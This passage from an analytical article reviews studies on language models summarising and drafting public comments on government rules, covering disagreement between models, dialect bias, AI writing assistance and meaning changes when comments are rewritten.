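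The models distinguished support from opposition with average accuracies of 92.7% to 95.6% on 150 comments that the researchers had labelled. But they organised the arguments very differently, with Mistral's model averaging 137 distinct themes and OpenAI's averaging 237. The researchers grouped similar themes before checking whether the models agreed about each comment. They then repeated the comparison with 17 categories from an earlier study by nutrition researchers.

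| Result for a comment | Models chose their own themes | Models used the 17 categories |
|---|---|---|
| All four agreed | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreed on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Najera and colleagues argue that the fixed categories hid the disagreement without resolving it, and the accuracy figures partly support this. With the 17 categories, the models identified positions well but matched the human choice of theme only 41% to 70% of the time. An agency that checked only positions would therefore miss most of the models' errors about people's arguments.

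Some of the disagreement in the first column is less serious. A convenience-store worker objected that minimum stock levels would make food spoil. The models labeled this "small store burden", "Inventory waste" and, in two cases, small business impact. All of these are reasonable readings, but the choice of label could still affect policy, because an official looking for evidence about food waste might find the comment only under "Inventory waste".

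The researchers also had a person and the four models label 40 comments, then revise their labels after seeing the models' labels. The person changed 21 labels, and nine of the new ones expressed ideas that had not appeared in the first round. Najera and colleagues present this as a reason to involve people in the analysis. However, Meta's Llama model produced 12 new ideas, while the OpenAI and Google models produced none. The person also wrote longer labels than the models, such as "Unworkable requirements for convenience stores", which could have made the software that grouped the labels more likely to separate them from the others. The study included only one person, so it cannot show what human readers generally add.

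The comparison can save staff time only if it flags a manageable number of comments. When the models chose their own themes, they assigned three or four different themes to 987 of the 1,260 comments. With the fixed categories, that number fell to 156, but staff would then rely on categories that the models often misapplied.

Disagreement between models also cannot reveal a bias that they all share. In Törnberg's test, for example, all 19 models rated texts in African American Language (AAL) as less professional. Najera and colleagues did not report whether models disagreed more about short or informal comments. Rewriting some comments in another style and running all four models again would test for both problems.

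### Retraining the model

Developers could instead train a model to ignore style. Kondapally and colleagues did this with pairs of tweets, one in AAL and the other in standard English. They had a model score the standard tweet on its own, then trained the model to give both versions that score. If the original score was wrong, this trains the model to give both versions the wrong score.

The training reduced bias on some traits when Llama-3.1-8B rated one tweet at a time. The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved. Its introduction lists intelligence, calmness, politeness, sophistication and articulation, while a figure caption lists unsophistication, stupidity, incoherence, determination and sophistication. The improvements did not hold consistently when the model saw both tweets together, where the original bias was usually larger. Instructions to avoid bias also helped in most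 cases, but the results varied from run to run.

Other changes to scoring have had similar limits. Judging texts one at a time removed the hedging penalty in Datta and Baitalik's test, but an agency with limited space still has to choose between comments. Correcting retrievers' scores for perplexity did not reliably remove their bias.

### Helping people write

People can also use AI to write in a style that officials and models prefer. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) asked participants to write mock comments on a policy proposal, some with help from a language model. Participants at every education level found writing easier with the model, and reviewers rated the assisted comments higher. But the model did not improve how well participants felt they understood the proposal, and education remained the strongest predictor of understanding.

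The help did not improve quality ratings more for any one education group, so it did not close the gap between groups. Arsenault and Kreps argue that it may still bring less-educated people's comments up to the standard that officials take seriously. This could work if an agency considers every comment above a fixed standard. But if it reads only the best hundred, improving everyone's comments equally would not change which ones it reads.

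Higher ratings also do not show that a comment says what its author wanted to say. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) studied what models write when no person supplies an opinion. They collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal rules, selected 558 rulemakings, and had models read each proposed rule and write comments on how it should change. The table compares the claims people made with those made by GPT-5 mini.

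| Share of claims | People | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Make a procedural argument | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Appeal to values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Draw on experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Oppose the proposal | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Recommend modifying it | 43.8% | 85.9% |

Without special instructions, 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched something a real commenter had said about the same rule, while their writing style matched real comments 65% to 80% of the time. Asking a model to write as a member of a particular group, such as a labour union, raised the share of matching claims by at most 2.2 points. Giving GPT-5 facts and evidence from comments on other rules raised it more, from 18.1% to 24.7%.

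These figures describe comments written entirely by AI, so they probably overstate the problem for people who use a chatbot to polish a complaint. They are more relevant to someone who pastes in a proposal and asks for a comment. That person could submit a well-written procedural argument for modest changes even if they opposed the whole rule because of a personal experience. A writing assistant could reduce this risk by asking what the person thinks and has experienced before drafting, but neither study tested this.

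In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini to use as much or as little as they wanted. Essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common with heavy use of the model. People without a firm opinion may have chosen to use it more, so the model did not necessarily change anyone's mind.

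### Rewriting everyone in one style

An agency could rewrite every comment in the same plain style before analysing it, so that individuals would not have to use AI themselves. This would remove spelling errors and dialect that a model might penalise. Evidence from other tasks suggests that this could change how models treat some texts. For example, Tang and colleagues found that translating health questions from AAL into mainstream English improved the results of three of the six retrievers they tested. But researchers have not tested whether standardising public comments makes a summary fairer, and the rewriting can introduce errors.

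Abdulhai and colleagues compared how students and three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their essays after getting expert feedback. The researchers gave the models the original essays and the same feedback, and asked for several kinds of revision, including one that corrected only grammar. The models' revisions moved the essays' embeddings further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction.

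Style alone can change an embedding, so a changed embedding does not prove that the meaning changed. In a clearer example from the paper, a student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's judgement. It also removed "perhaps" and added a condition under which the country would be ready.

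The expert feedback may have contributed to such changes, because it covered the essays' arguments as well as their wording. A model given only the essay might have changed it less. Still, an agency could not safely assume that a model told to fix grammar would leave people's opinions intact.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that AI rewrites of personal narratives contained fewer words linking causes to effects and more abstract language, whether the instruction was to "improve" the text or only to "rewrite" it. In a consultation, an account of how a missed phone call led to another month's charge might become a general statement about billing problems, and the official reading it would not learn how the charge happened.

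A formal paragraph needs few changes when rewritten, but a comment in dialect may need many, and each change can introduce an error. Rewriting could therefore lose the most meaning for the people it is supposed to help. Researchers can check for this by measuring style and meaning separately, as *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025) did for Greek dialects. People rated how standard each rewritten sentence was and how well it preserved the original meaning. GPT-4o combined with linguistic rules scored highest on both, and people preferred its version about 90% of the time.

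An agency could limit the damage by using rewritten comments only for searching and sorting, then giving the originals to the model that writes the summary. This would help a retriever that favours polished prose find informal comments, but the summarising model could still give them less weight because of their style. If the agency wanted to summarise the rewritten versions instead, it could show each person the new text before they submitted it and let them correct any mistakes.
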